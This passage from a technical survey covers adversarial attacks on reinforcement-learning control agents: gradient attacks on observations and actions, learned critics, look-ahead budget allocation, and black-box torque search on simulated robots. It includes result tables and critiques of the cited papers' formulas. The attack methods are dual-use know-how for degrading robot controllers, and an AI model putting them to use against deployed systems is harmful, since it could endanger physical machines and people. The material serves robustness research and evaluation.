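The rule is less decisive for agents that act through a learned model of their world. *CIVA* minimises the victim's value estimate at the perturbed image, yet it outperformed five other attacks on DreamerV3, which is such an agent. On a simulated walking task with a budget of 24/255 per pixel, it cut the return by 26%, compared with 13% for ordinary PGD on the same value estimate and 5% for a version of *CIVA* that used the victim's prediction of the next reward. *ARB4WM* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested four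 related agents on 20 tasks and found that attacks on the value estimate could be as damaging as attacks on the policy. This is probably because these agents compute the value estimate and the policy from the same internal state, so a perturbation that distorts one tends to distort the other.

### The update, step by step

*On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2022) gives the full procedure. Safe reinforcement learning uses two scores, a reward for doing the task and a cost for breaking a safety constraint. Training looks for the policy with the highest reward among those whose expected total cost stays below a threshold. Each score has its own Q function, and Liu and colleagues built one attack that maximises the Q for cost and another that maximises the Q for reward.

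Let $s^0$ be the true state. The attacker repeats

$$s^{k+1} = \Pi\big(s^k + \eta\,\nabla_{s^k} Q(s^0, \pi(s^k))\big).$$

1. Feed the current false observation $s^k$ to the policy and read off the action.
2. Feed that action and the true state $s^0$ to the critic.
3. Compute the slope of Q with respect to the action, then propagate it back through the policy to get the slope with respect to each observation number.
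4. Move the observation by $\eta$ times that slope.
5. Project the result into the allowed ball, whose centre remains $s^0$.
6. Stop after $K$ rounds, or earlier if both Q and the observation have almost stopped changing.

The minus sign in the paper's printed formula would lower Q. That is right for MinQ, but both attacks are meant to raise Q. In the one-number example, with $\eta = 0.4$, the victim first sees 1 and outputs −0.5. The slope of Q with respect to the action is −1 and the slope of the policy is −0.5, so the gradient is their product, 0.5, and the observation moves down to 0.8. The next gradient is 0.6, which would take the observation to 0.56, but projection brings it back to 0.7.

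Liu and colleagues add a practical reason for keeping $s^0$ in the critic, which is that a Q network may give unreliable values for states absent from its training data.

### Attacks that raise the reward

An attacker can make a well-trained safe policy violate its constraint by raising the policy's reward. The policy already earns the most that the constraint allows, so any behaviour that earns more must break the constraint. Such an attack is also hard to notice, because an operator who watches the reward sees nothing wrong.

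Liu and colleagues attacked car, drone and ant robots in two tasks. In Run, the robot must move fast between two boundaries without exceeding a speed limit. In Circle, it earns reward for following a circle that extends beyond the safe region. The budgets are in the $\ell_\infty$ norm. Each entry gives reward / cost, averaged over five training runs with 50 episodes each.

| Task | Budget | No attack | Maximum-cost attack | Maximum-reward attack |
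|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 0.05 | 561 / 0.2 | 625 / 184 | 625 / 184 |
| Drone-Run | 0.025 | 346 / 0 | 340 / 79 | 359 / 79 |
| Ant-Run | 0.025 | 703 / 1.3 | 693 / 66 | 714 / 121 |
| Car-Circle | 0.05 | 447 / 1.3 | 248 / 39 | 296 / 89 |
| Drone-Circle | 0.025 | 707 / 4.6 | 153 / 24 | 122 / 20 |
| Ant-Circle | 0.025 | 187 / 4.5 | 186 / 67 | 232 / 81 |

Policies with almost no violations became unsafe in every task. The maximum-reward attack maintained the reward in four of the six tasks. In Car-Circle and Drone-Circle it reduced the reward sharply, so it wasn't stealthy in those tasks and failed at its own objective.

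### Changing the action as much as possible

Zhang and colleagues wanted to test policies without depending on the quality of a critic. Their maximal action difference (MAD) attack ignores value altogether and pushes the victim's action distribution as far as possible from the original:

$$L(\delta) = -D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid s+\delta)\big).$$

$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. For a policy that outputs a mean $\mu_i$ for each action number and adds random noise of fixed spread $\sigma_i$, it equals

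$$\frac12 \sum_i \frac{\big(\mu_i(s) - \mu_i(s+\delta)\big)^2}{\sigma_i^2}.$$

A torque that moves by 0.2 contributes 2 to the objective if its spread is 0.1, and only 0.125 if its spread is 0.4. The attack therefore favours the joints that the policy normally controls most precisely.

The divergence is zero at $\delta = 0$, its lowest possible value, so the gradient there is also zero and plain PGD would never leave its starting point. Zhang and colleagues therefore add random noise to each step.

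They justify the attack with a theorem. The most that any observation attack can take from the victim's value is

$$2\left[1 + \frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right] R_{\max}\, D,$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward in absolute value and $D$ is the largest change in action probabilities that an allowed perturbation can cause, on a scale from 0 to 1. Small changes in the policy therefore mean small losses. But with $\gamma = 0.99$ the factor in front of $D$ is about 19,800 $R_{\max}$, while no attack could take more than 200 $R_{\max}$ in any case. The bound says something new only when $D$ is below about 1%. It also works in one direction only, since a large change in the action may do no harm.

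In the *CIVA* experiments on the walking task, MAD and another attack that maximises the change in the action distribution moved it by almost the same amount, with divergences of 0.75 and 0.78. But MAD cut the return by 2%, while the other attack cut it by 19%. On Pong, MAD did more damage, lowering the score from 21 to 7, while the other attack lowered it only to 19. Each figure is an average of just five episodes, but the differences are large.

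### A critic trained for the attack

The second attack of Zhang and colleagues keeps the idea of minimising Q but replaces the victim's critic. The attacker records the victim's ordinary behaviour and trains a new Q network on it, with parameters $\theta$, by minimising

$$\sum_i \big[r_i + \gamma Q_\theta(s'_i,a'_i) - Q_\theta(s_i,a_i)\big]^2 + \lambda \sum_i \max_{\hat a \in B(a_i)} \big[Q_\theta(s_i,\hat a) - Q_\theta(s_i,a_i)\big]^2.$$

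The first sum makes each forecast agree with the reward that followed plus the forecast for the next step, a standard learning rule named Sarsa after the sequence state, action, reward, state, action. The second sum penalises sharp changes in Q when the action changes slightly, where $B(a_i)$ is a small set of actions around the recorded one. Without this penalty, Q can have steep slopes that correspond to nothing in the environment, and the gradient would follow them. The attacker then runs MinQ with the new critic. Zhang and colleagues named this attack Robust Sarsa, where "robust" describes the critic, not the victim.

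The penalty made a large difference in some tasks. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, an attack using an ordinary Sarsa critic left a PPO policy with a return of 2,757, while one using the robust critic left it with 779. For a DDPG policy balancing a pendulum, the ordinary critic did no damage and the robust one cut the return from 1,000 to 92. On Humanoid, the ordinary critic did more damage, leaving a return of 716 compared with 1,036 for the robust one.

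The next table gives the returns of ordinary PPO policies over 50 episodes, with $\ell_\infty$ budgets on normalised states.

| Task | Budget | No attack | Random noise | Lowest V | MAD | Robust critic | Robust critic + MAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.075 | 3,168 | 2,915 | 1,799 | 1,505 | 779 | 734 |
| Walker2d | 0.05 | 4,620 | 4,480 | 4,589 | 4,469 | 914 | 927 |
| Humanoid | 0.075 | 5,271 | 5,648 | 5,495 | 1,140 | 1,036 | 884 |

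Minimising V did less damage than random noise on Walker2d, which is consistent with the argument about true states, and the Humanoid policy earned slightly more under this attack than without one. MAD did no more damage than noise on Walker2d but removed most of the return on Humanoid. The robust critic cut the return by 75% to 80% in all three tasks. The comparison favoured it, because Zhang and colleagues trained several critics with different settings and reported the one that did the most damage.

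### A trap for the one-step attacker

An attacker who relies on Q can miss the worst trajectory even if Q is perfect. Suppose the attacker can make the victim take either of two actions, and ignore discounting.

- Action $x$ leads to a total return of 5.
- Action $y$ pays 2 and leads to a state where the victim would earn 8 if left alone, but where an attacker can force a return of −20.

Q gives the victim's return when no attack follows the first action, so $Q(x) = 5$ and $Q(y) = 2 + 8 = 10$. The one-step attacker picks $x$, and the victim gets 5. An attacker that plans ahead picks $y$ and attacks again in the next state, so the victim gets 2 − 20 = −18. The one-step attacker misses this worst trajectory because $y$ has the higher Q-value.

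The missing quantity is the victim's Q under continued attack. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025) derives the exact gradient of the return with respect to the adversary's parameters, and its formula uses the Q of the victim and adversary acting together. Substituting this Q makes the problem circular, because the best attack depends on Q and Q depends on the attack. Updating each in turn until neither changes amounts to solving the attacker's own decision process. In practice, an attacker that always picks $x$ also never reaches the state after $y$, so its records don't show what it could do there.

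Liu and colleagues define their attacks by the outcome of the whole episode, but compute them from the Q of the undisturbed policy. Their proof that the attacks are optimal treats the two as equivalent, but the example shows that they can differ. In their experiments, the maximum-reward attack caused far more cost than the maximum-cost attack in Ant-Run (121 against 66) and Car-Circle (89 against 39), so the maximum-cost attack did not actually maximise cost. Myopia could explain this, as could errors in the learned critic or an incomplete gradient search.

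### The case for one-step attacks

One-step attacks take little compute. According to the survey by Schott and colleagues, FGSM takes one forward and one backward pass through the network per observation, and PGD takes tens to hundreds. Liu and colleagues report that their search converges within 10 milliseconds, and a control step in Ant lasts 50 milliseconds, so an attacker could run the search in real time. These attacks require the victim's weights and, in some cases, a critic, which the attacker can train from recorded behaviour, but they don't require a model of the environment. They also benefit from feedback, because the attacker computes each perturbation from the current state.

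Perturbations chosen separately can also reduce the score to its minimum, so that a planner could not lower it further. Zhang and colleagues attacked deep Q-networks, which take the action with the highest Q-value, in four Atari games. They used the simplest surrogate, lowering the probability of the preferred action, with ten PGD steps and a budget of 1/255 per pixel. The Pong score fell from 21 to −21, the lowest possible. Freeway fell from 34 to 0, RoadRunner from about 45,500 to 0, and BankHeist from 1,308 to 56.

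When a one-step attack does little damage, it is hard to tell whether the policy is robust or the surrogate is poor. One Hopper policy that Zhang and colleagues had trained to resist attacks earned 3,704 points undisturbed and 3,443 under MAD, so it seemed nearly immune. With the same budget, an attack using the robust critic reduced its return to 1,236. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) later tested each agent against hundreds of adversaries, including 30 settings of the robust critic, and used the lowest return as the agent's score.

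## Gradient attacks on actions

An attacker who perturbs the action directly doesn't have to differentiate through the victim's network. The environment receives $a+\delta$, so the gradient of a surrogate such as $Q(s,a)$ with respect to the action is also its gradient with respect to the perturbation $\delta$. The attacker still needs a surrogate that predicts how much harm the changed action will do.

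Lee and colleagues published two such attacks in the AAAI proceedings in April 2020. The Myopic Action Space (MAS) attack limits the perturbation at each step and treats the steps separately. The Look-ahead Action Space (LAS) attack spreads one budget over a short window of steps. Both assume that the attacker can alter commands on their way to the actuators, has the victim's weights and can run the training environment. They also assume that the victim has no active defence.

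### The myopic attack

At each step $t$, MAS aims to solve

$$\min_{\|\delta_t\|_p \le b}\; \big[\, r(s_t, a_t+\delta_t) + r(s_{t+1}, a_{t+1}) + \dots + r(s_T, a_T) \,\big].$$

The victim acts undisturbed after step $t$, so this objective is the victim's ordinary Q-value without discounting. Like other one-step attacks, MAS therefore does not account for later perturbations.

The attacker can't differentiate the true reward, so the choice of surrogate depends on how the victim was trained.

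- For a double deep Q-network (double DQN), a value-based agent, the surrogate is the learned Q function. The attacker samples random actions and estimates the slope numerically.
- For a PPO agent, which has no Q function, the surrogate is the probability density that the policy assigns to an action. Lee and colleagues assume that probable actions earn high rewards, so they look for improbable ones. They calculate this slope exactly.

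The attacker takes one or more gradient steps away from the intended action, projects the total change onto the ball of radius $b$, and sends the perturbed action to the environment. Projection in the $\ell_1$ norm tends to concentrate the change in a few actuators, while projection in the $\ell_2$ norm preserves the direction of the change.

The density is a poor predictor of how much harm a perturbation does. PPO policies for continuous control usually sample each motor command from a bell curve. The curve is symmetric, so equal and opposite perturbations of the mean action lower the density by the same amount, and the attacker can't use it to choose between them. In the earlier one-number system, the victim in state 1 outputs −0.5 and earns −0.25 on the next step. A perturbation of +0.3 lowers that reward to −0.64, but a perturbation of −0.3 raises it to −0.04.

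The slope of the density is zero at the mean, so the search has no direction there. If the victim samples an action slightly away from the mean, gradient descent pushes it further in the same direction, so the attack amplifies the policy's random noise.

The double DQN has a similar limitation. A DQN normally chooses from a list of actions, so Lee and colleagues used Normalized Advantage Functions, which extend it to continuous actions. This method represents Q as a quadratic function of the action that peaks at the preferred action and falls equally in opposite directions. Attacks using these surrogates can still find damaging perturbations, because a large error in either direction often hurts a finely tuned controller. But the surrogates measure an action's distance from the victim's preferred action better than they measure its consequences.

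### The look-ahead attack

LAS begins with a copy of the victim and a copy of the environment, started from the same random seed as the real one. At each real step, the attacker does the following:

1. Bring the copy to the current state and simulate the next $H$ steps, where $H$ is the horizon.
2. At each simulated step, compute the gradient of the surrogate and use it to propose a perturbation.
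3. Measure the size of each proposed perturbation, which gives a list of $H$ norms.
4. Project this list onto a ball of radius $B$, the total budget. The projected numbers become the budgets for the individual steps.
5. Shrink each perturbation to fit its own budget.
6. Apply the first perturbation to the real action and discard the rest.
7. Subtract the size of that perturbation from $B$, reduce $H$ by one, and plan again.

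When the horizon reaches zero, the attacker restores the original $B$ and $H$ and starts a new window. Lee and colleagues chose a shrinking window, rather than the sliding window of constant length that replanning controllers often use, to give LAS and MAS comparable budgets.

Step 1 was slow in their implementation because the attacker replayed every earlier action from the start of the episode. Over 1,000 steps, that adds up to 499,500 simulated steps, not counting planning. An attacker who can set the simulator's state directly avoids the replay. With a physical robot, the attacker would need to observe the robot's state accurately enough to set the simulator to match it.

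### Projecting the budget

Suppose that the window has three steps, the proposed perturbations have norms of 3, 1 and 0.5, and the total budget is 3.

Under an $\ell_1$ budget across time, the norms add up to 4.5, which is 1.5 over the budget. Subtracting the same amount from each norm and replacing negative results with zero gives the nearest point in the ball. Here that amount is 0.5, and the step budgets become (2.5, 0.5, 0). This operation, called soft-thresholding, eliminates small perturbations entirely.

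Under an $\ell_2$ budget, the list has length $\sqrt{9+1+0.25}$, or about 3.20. Multiplying each number by 3/3.20 gives (2.81, 0.94, 0.47), which keeps all three perturbations in their original proportions.

These lists give only the size of each step's perturbation, which is usually a vector of several numbers. If the norm within a step is $\ell_2$, the attacker scales the vector to its new size. For an $\ell_1$ budget across time, this gives exactly the nearest allowed point. *Fast projections onto mixed-norm balls with applications* (Sra, 2012) derives the projection and finds the amount to subtract by solving one equation.

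With $\ell_1$ norms both within and across steps, the two-stage procedure stays inside the budget but can miss the nearest point. For example, with perturbations of (3, 0) and (1, 1) and a total budget of 3, LAS first reduces their norms from 3 and 2 to 2 and 1, giving (2, 0) and (0.5, 0.5). The nearest point is (2.33, 0) and (0.33, 0.33), because the correct projection subtracts the same amount from every nonzero entry.

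Lee and colleagues' formula for the $\ell_2$ projection has a more serious problem. It divides by the list's $\ell_2$ norm even when the plan is already within the budget. Sra's projection leaves such a plan unchanged, as a projection should. For example, if the norms are 0.3, 0.1 and 0.05, the printed formula enlarges them to 2.81, 0.94 and 0.47. When the gradients are tiny, an attack that follows these formulas would therefore use its full $\ell_2$ budget but only part of its $\ell_1$ budget, because soft-thresholding can only shrink a perturbation.

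The budget update in step 7 causes another discrepancy. The pseudocode and the text both subtract the size of each perturbation, whatever the norm. This is correct for an $\ell_1$ budget, but an $\ell_2$ budget requires subtracting squares. The next table shows the effect for a budget of 3 and a horizon of 5, when all proposed perturbations are equally large and exceed the budget.

| Attack | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Sum |
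|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAS, $b = B/H$ | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 3.00 |
| LAS, $\ell_1$ across time | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 3.00 |
| LAS, $\ell_2$, plain subtraction | 1.34 | 0.83 | 0.48 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 3.00 |
| LAS, $\ell_2$, squares subtracted | 1.34 | 1.34 | 1.34 | 1.34 | 1.34 | 6.71 |

With plain subtraction, the $\ell_2$ attack uses the same total perturbation as MAS but concentrates it at the start of each window. With the correct update, the attack spreads it evenly but uses more than twice as much. An advantage over MAS in the experiments could therefore come from better timing, larger bursts or more perturbation overall.

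### What LAS leaves out of its plan

*ASGARD (2026)*, a study of defences for drones, describes LAS as planning across several steps with the agent's dynamics, which is true of its goal but only partly true of its algorithm. In the pseudocode, the copied environment advances with the victim's unperturbed action, $a_{t,k}$. The constraints in the formal problem also omit the perturbation $\delta_j$, giving the next state as $E(s_j, a_j)$, where $E$ is the environment's transition function.

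The simulation therefore predicts where the victim would go if nobody attacked it. Suppose the first perturbation would tip a robot to the left. In the second simulated state the robot is still upright, so the attacker computes the second perturbation for the wrong posture. Replanning partly corrects this, since the attacker sees the real posture at the next step. But by then the attacker has already decided how much of the budget to use on the first perturbation.

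LAS also computes a separate gradient at each simulated step and never differentiates the return through the dynamics. How much this matters depends on the surrogate. If the attacker has an exact Q function, the gradient of Q at each step of the undisturbed trajectory equals the gradient of the whole return with respect to that step's perturbation, because Q already accounts for how the change affects later steps when the other perturbations are zero. The plan is then accurate for very small perturbations but becomes inaccurate when they are large enough to interact.

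The earlier three-step example, in which half of each state carries over to the next, shows the size of the error. With an exact Q function, the three slopes have magnitudes 1.31, 0.63 and 0.25. Under an $\ell_2$ budget of 1, one large gradient step followed by projection gives the plan (0.89, 0.42, 0.17) and a return of −3.71. An even split gives −3.70, and the best plan, (0.73, 0.59, 0.33), gives −3.86. LAS allocates too little of the budget to the later steps because it computes their slopes at states that the first perturbation hasn't yet pushed away from zero.

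Subtracting each perturbation's size directly from the budget makes this worse. After the first perturbation of 0.89, only 0.11 of the budget remains, and the final return is −2.73. Even using the whole budget on the first step would give a lower return, −2.95.

With the density surrogate, LAS doesn't have even the small-perturbation guarantee. The density describes the policy's preferences in one state, not later rewards. LAS then divides the budget according to how sharply the density changes at each simulated step, which may not match when the victim is vulnerable. True multi-step gradients need a differentiable model of the environment, which LAS doesn't use.

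### The convergence theorem

Lee and colleagues argue that gradient descent on a surrogate is a noisy version of gradient descent on the true objective. They write the update as

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi\big(x_t - \eta \nabla f(x_t) + \xi_t\big),$$

where $f$ is the true objective, $x$ contains the perturbations and $\xi_t$ is the error from using the surrogate. According to the theorem mentioned earlier, the search ends close to some local minimum of $f$ with high probability, provided that:

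- the errors are independent of one another, identically distributed and bounded, with a mean of zero and equal variance in every direction;
- the objective and the constraint function are smooth, and their slopes and curvatures don't change too abruptly;
- the objective has a bounded range.

Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the independence of the errors is "hard to verify". The assumption looks implausible for a fixed network, because a Q network that overestimates the value of a torque in some state does so every time the search visits that point. The errors therefore don't average out, and the search can converge reliably to a minimum of the surrogate that isn't a minimum of the return.

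Ge, Huang and colleagues (2015) proved the theorem in *Escaping From Saddle Points*, where they studied why gradient methods don't get stuck at saddle points. At a saddle point, the gradient is zero but the function still falls in some direction. Ge and colleagues add random noise to each step so that the search moves off the saddle point and continues downhill.

Their result also requires the function to be "strict saddle", a condition that the attack paper's version omits. This means that every point has a substantial slope, a direction in which the function curves clearly downwards, or a well-shaped local minimum nearby. Flat regions violate this condition, and they are common in action attacks because a motor command that has reached its maximum has no further effect when the attacker increases it.

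The constraints don't match either. Ge and colleagues treat problems with no constraints or with equality constraints, but a budget is an inequality constraint because the attacker may use less than the full amount. Their main theorem for the unconstrained case also requires on the order of $1/\eta^2$ steps, up to logarithmic factors, or about 10,000 for a step size of 0.01. The restated theorem gives a far smaller bound, which grows only with a power of the logarithm of $1/\eta^2$. So the theorem is a reason to try gradient search with a surrogate, but it doesn't establish that MAS or LAS converges.

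### Experiments on five simulated tasks

Lee and colleagues attacked PPO agents in five tasks and double DQN agents in two of them. In Lunar Lander, the agent has to land a spacecraft gently using a main engine and side thrusters. In Bipedal Walker, it controls a two-legged robot with four motors. The other three tasks, Hopper, Half-Cheetah and Walker, use robots in the MuJoCo physics simulator. The researchers tested horizons of 5 and 10 steps, with ten episodes for each condition.

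| Victim and task | Total budgets $B$ | Range of $b = B/H$ |
|---|---|---|
| PPO and double DQN, Lunar Lander | 3, 4, 5 | 0.3 to 1.0 |
| PPO, Bipedal Walker | 7, 8, 9 | 0.7 to 1.8 |
| Double DQN, Bipedal Walker | 3, 4, 5 | 0.3 to 1.0 |
| PPO, Hopper, Half-Cheetah and Walker | 2, 3, 4 | 0.2 to 0.8 |

Many of these perturbations are large. Each motor command in Bipedal Walker ranges from −1 to 1, and an $\ell_2$ perturbation of 1.8 can shift all four commands by 0.9 at once. An attacker with that budget nearly controls the walker, so the results at smaller budgets are better evidence of the victims' robustness.

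MAS and a baseline that added random perturbations both had a per-step limit of $B/H$. LAS generally lowered the return more than MAS, and when Lee and colleagues compared mean returns over a range of budgets, LAS lowered them at least as much as MAS. On the PPO lander with a budget of 3 and a horizon of 5, LAS reduced the return but MAS seemed harmless, so a test that used only MAS at that budget would have made the lander look robust. With a budget of 5, MAS had a visible effect and LAS had a severe one, and the gap between them was wider.

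The MuJoCo robots differed in their sensitivity to MAS, with Walker the least affected. In Half-Cheetah, MAS shifted the whole distribution of returns downwards even with a budget of 2. In Hopper and Walker, it lowered the median return and widened the spread, because some episodes were almost unaffected.

The attacks harmed the double DQN agents more than the PPO agents. Lee and colleagues suggest that PPO's randomised training made its policies more tolerant of disturbances. The surrogate could also explain the difference, since a learned Q function contains information about future rewards, unlike an action density. The experiments can't separate the two explanations because each type of victim had its own surrogate.

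### Why spreading the attack did more damage

LAS was usually stronger with an $\ell_2$ budget across time than with an $\ell_1$ budget. The $\ell_1$ attacks came in short, strong bursts. On the lander, they tended to switch off the main engine, but the victim could often fire it again in time to avoid a crash. The $\ell_2$ attacks were more frequent, so the victim had no time to recover between them.

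Limits on the actuators strengthen this effect. Once a burst has turned an engine off, more perturbation in the same direction achieves nothing, and the attacker would do better to use it at another step. The capped loss in the earlier example favoured spreading the perturbation out for the same reason.

But the projection formulas may explain part of the advantage of $\ell_2$. In the PPO lander, the $\ell_1$ attack fell to zero after about step 30 of the plotted episode. A shortage of budget can't be the reason, because the budget was renewed with every window. Small gradients could explain the drop if the $\ell_2$ formula enlarged them and the $\ell_1$ formula left them unchanged. In that case, $\ell_2$ did better partly because it used more of the available perturbation.

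The PPO agent in Bipedal Walker was an exception, because both versions of the attack used relatively little perturbation and spread it over time. This agent had learned to bend one knee and drag itself forward with the other, and Lee and colleagues suspect that such a stable gait was hard to disrupt.

With a horizon of 5, LAS's advantage also stopped growing above a certain budget in several cases, probably because the actions were already as bad as the actuators allowed. On the PPO lander, this happened at a budget of about 3 when the norm within each step was $\ell_1$, which put most of the perturbation on one actuator. With an $\ell_2$ norm instead, the advantage kept growing.

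A longer horizon usually weakened the attack, since the same budget had to cover more steps. The pattern wasn't consistent, partly because victims failed in different ways. The PPO lander kept firing its engines and hovered, so it lost reward for as long as the episode lasted. The double DQN lander crashed immediately, which ended the episode before it could lose much more reward.

### Which actuators the attack used

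LAS divides each perturbation among the actuators, and the split might show which ones a policy depends on most. With a budget of 4 and a horizon of 5, the attack on the PPO lander perturbed the main engine more than the side thrusters in all but one of the plotted episodes. In the first episode, it stopped perturbing the side thrusters after 270 steps. The lander touched the ground, rose again and hovered until time ran out, burning fuel. Pushing it sideways would have lowered the reward only a little more.

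The attack also concentrated on the main engine of the double DQN lander. In most episodes of the double DQN version of Bipedal Walker, it perturbed the left hip the most. Lee and colleagues propose using such results to find and protect vulnerable actuators.

For PPO victims, the density surrogate complicates this diagnosis. The slope for each actuator is proportional to the sampled action's distance from the mean, divided by the square of the spread. A typical distance is about one spread, so the typical slope is proportional to one over the spread. An actuator with a spread of 0.1 therefore receives about four times as much perturbation as one with a spread of 0.4, regardless of its effect on the reward. The attack may be identifying the actuator that the policy controls most precisely. Such an actuator is often an important one, and the agreement between the two landers supports the original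 interpretation. A direct test would perturb each actuator by the same amount and compare the returns.

### Planning ahead with the same budget at each step

The comparison between MAS and LAS changes the form of the budget along with the amount of planning. Nie, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization*, kept an $\ell_\infty$ limit $\epsilon$ on the action at every step and changed only the critic. One attack minimised the victim's ordinary Q. The other minimised a critic that expects the attack to continue:

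$$Q_{\text{adv}}(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \pi(s')}\, Q_{\text{adv}}(s', a'+\delta)\Big].$$

A one-step attacker needs this quantity to avoid the trap described earlier. The minimum in the formula represents the best perturbation at the next step, and the same formula applies to all later steps. Nie and colleagues prove that repeated updates converge to the victim's true value under the strongest feedback adversary. In practice, they fit the critic with a neural network and approximate each minimum with PGD, so the attack has no such guarantee.

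They trained a separate pair of critics for each victim. The baselines were random perturbations within the limit and random perturbations at full size, which moved each actuator by $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$. The table gives mean returns over ten training runs and 100 episodes for victims without robust training. TD3 is an improved version of DDPG.

| Victim | No attack | Random | Random, full size | Ordinary Q | Adversary-aware Q |
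|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, Ant | 2,964 | 2,429 | 1,876 | 540 | −114 |
| PPO, Walker2d | 4,324 | 4,283 | 3,992 | 2,511 | 1,319 |
| PPO, Hopper | 3,180 | 2,916 | 2,713 | 1,551 | 1,473 |
| TD3, Ant | 5,548 | 5,447 | 4,656 | 3,435 | 719 |
| TD3, Walker2d | 3,953 | 3,925 | 3,581 | 1,938 | 740 |
| TD3, Hopper | 3,155 | 2,145 | 2,134 | 1,110 | 621 |
| TD3, HalfCheetah | 9,745 | 8,985 | 7,661 | 5,984 | 2,941 |

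The damage from a perturbation depends heavily on its direction as well as its size. On the PPO Ant, full-size random perturbations removed 37% of the return, while perturbations chosen to minimise ordinary Q removed 82%. An attack therefore loses much of its effect if its surrogate can't distinguish opposite directions.

Attacks using the adversary-aware critic reduced every victim's return the most. On the TD3 Ant, using the ordinary critic removed 38% of the return, and using the adversary-aware one removed 87%. On the PPO Hopper, the difference between the two was smaller than the standard errors. These results are stronger evidence for planning than the LAS box plots, because both attackers could use the same amount of perturbation at every step. Planning also requires no simulation during the attack, because the critic learns it beforehand.

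An attacker may be able to reach the sensors as well as the actuators. *SAJA (2025)* uses PGD to attack teams of agents through both. A joint attack with a limit of 0.03 on observations and 0.03 on actions did about as much damage as an action attack with a limit of 0.08. In MPE, a set of simple multi-agent simulations, however, no joint attack outperformed an observation attack with a larger combined limit. The combined limit is the sum of the observation and action limits, although a change of 0.03 in a sensor reading and in a motor command may differ greatly in the effort required and in how easily someone would notice them.

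### Searching without the victim's gradients

An action attack can be a search over very few numbers. Otomo, Kera and Kawamoto (2022), in *Adversarial joint attacks on legged robots*, gave each joint one number for the whole episode and multiplied its torque by a constant factor:

$$a'_{i,t} = (1+\delta_i)\,a_{i,t}, \qquad |\delta_i| \le \epsilon.$$

For Ant, the attacker chooses only eight numbers, instead of eight for each of 1,000 steps. A constant factor is a better model of a badly calibrated or damaged motor than of a clever opponent. With $\epsilon = 0.5$, the attack can halve a torque or increase it by half, but it can't reverse a torque or add one when the policy outputs zero.

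The attack is black-box. The attacker tries a perturbation, simulates 100 walks and records the average return. Otomo and colleagues compared three ways of choosing the next perturbation.

- Random search draws every perturbation independently and keeps the most damaging one.
- Differential evolution maintains a population of perturbations. It takes the best one so far, adds a multiple of the difference between two others, and mixes the result with an existing member. The new candidate replaces that member if it lowers the return at least as much.
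- Numerical gradient descent changes one joint at a time and measures the effect on the return. For Ant, each gradient takes nine measurements: one for the current perturbation and one for each joint.

Each method had 1,250 minutes to attack PPO policies on Ant and 2,250 minutes on Humanoid, a two-legged robot with 17 joints. On Ant, differential evolution converged fastest and found the strongest attack. The gradient method probably did worse because of local minima and random variation between walks, which can hide the effect of a small change to one joint. Differential evolution is less affected by both because it compares perturbations that are far apart. However, with a population of 120, each generation takes 12,000 simulated walks.

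Limits of 0.3 or more substantially reduced Ant's return over 1,000 test episodes. With a limit of 0.5, the strongest perturbation was:

| Joint | Leg 1 | Leg 2 | Leg 3 | Leg 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hip | −0.01 | +0.44 | +0.33 | +0.49 |
| Ankle | +0.09 | +0.35 | +0.45 | +0.47 |

The attack strengthened three legs and left the fourth almost unchanged, which unbalanced the robot. The robot walked mainly with leg 4, and the extra torque there pushed the body upwards and tended to make it fall. Some of the lost reward may simply come from Ant's torque penalty. The penalty is proportional to the square of each torque, so increasing a torque by 45% roughly doubles its penalty even if the robot stays upright.

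Humanoid's return hardly changed at any limit up to 0.5. Otomo and colleagues suggest that the robot had learned to avoid falling because it fell so often in training, or that joint torques affect its walking less because fewer feet touch the ground. Differential evolution did no better than random search on Humanoid, so it may also have failed to find a damaging combination of changes. Any robustness applies only to constant changes in torque. Zhang and colleagues' attacks on observations cut the return of a different PPO policy for Humanoid by more than 80%.

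*Robustness Evaluation of Offline Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control Against Action Perturbations* (Ayabe, Otomo and colleagues, 2024) used the same search to compare online agents, which learn by acting in the environment, with offline agents, which learn only from recorded data. The next table averages results over three training methods of each kind, with 1,000 test episodes per method. The offline agents learned from recordings of well-trained policies.

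| Robot | Limit $\epsilon$ | Training | No attack | Random factors | Differential evolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.3 | Online | 3,039 | 2,036 | 426 |
| Hopper | 0.3 | Offline | 2,533 | 1,624 | 376 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.3 | Online | 7,187 | 5,997 | 4,180 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.3 | Offline | 10,814 | 7,756 | 595 |
| Ant | 0.5 | Online | 5,641 | 4,183 | 1,427 |
| Ant | 0.5 | Offline | 4,467 | 3,090 | −1,280 |

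Hopper has only three joints, so three fixed numbers were enough to remove 86% of the online agents' return. The attacker needed neither the victim's weights nor a gradient, but did need a simulator and thousands of trial episodes, which would be difficult to obtain with a physical robot.

Without an attack, the offline agents for HalfCheetah earned more than the online ones, but under the attack they earned much less. Ayabe and colleagues attribute this to the narrow range of situations in the recordings, since an agent that has only seen expert walking has no examples of how to recover from a bad movement. Offline agents trained on recordings of less skilled policies earned 5,536 without an attack, about half as much as those trained on expert data, but still earned 3,281 under the same attack.

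## Planning perturbations through a model of the environment

A perturbation at one step changes the next state, so the gradient of the whole return depends on how the environment responds to a small change in the action. A differentiable simulator supplies that response directly. Without one, the attacker can learn a model by recording transitions $(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$ and training a neural network $F$ to minimise

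$$\sum_t \|F(s_t,a_t) - s_{t+1}\|^2.$$

The attacker can then backpropagate through $F$ as well as through the victim's policy. If the reward has no usable formula, the attacker can train another network to predict it from the same recordings.

### The derivative of the return

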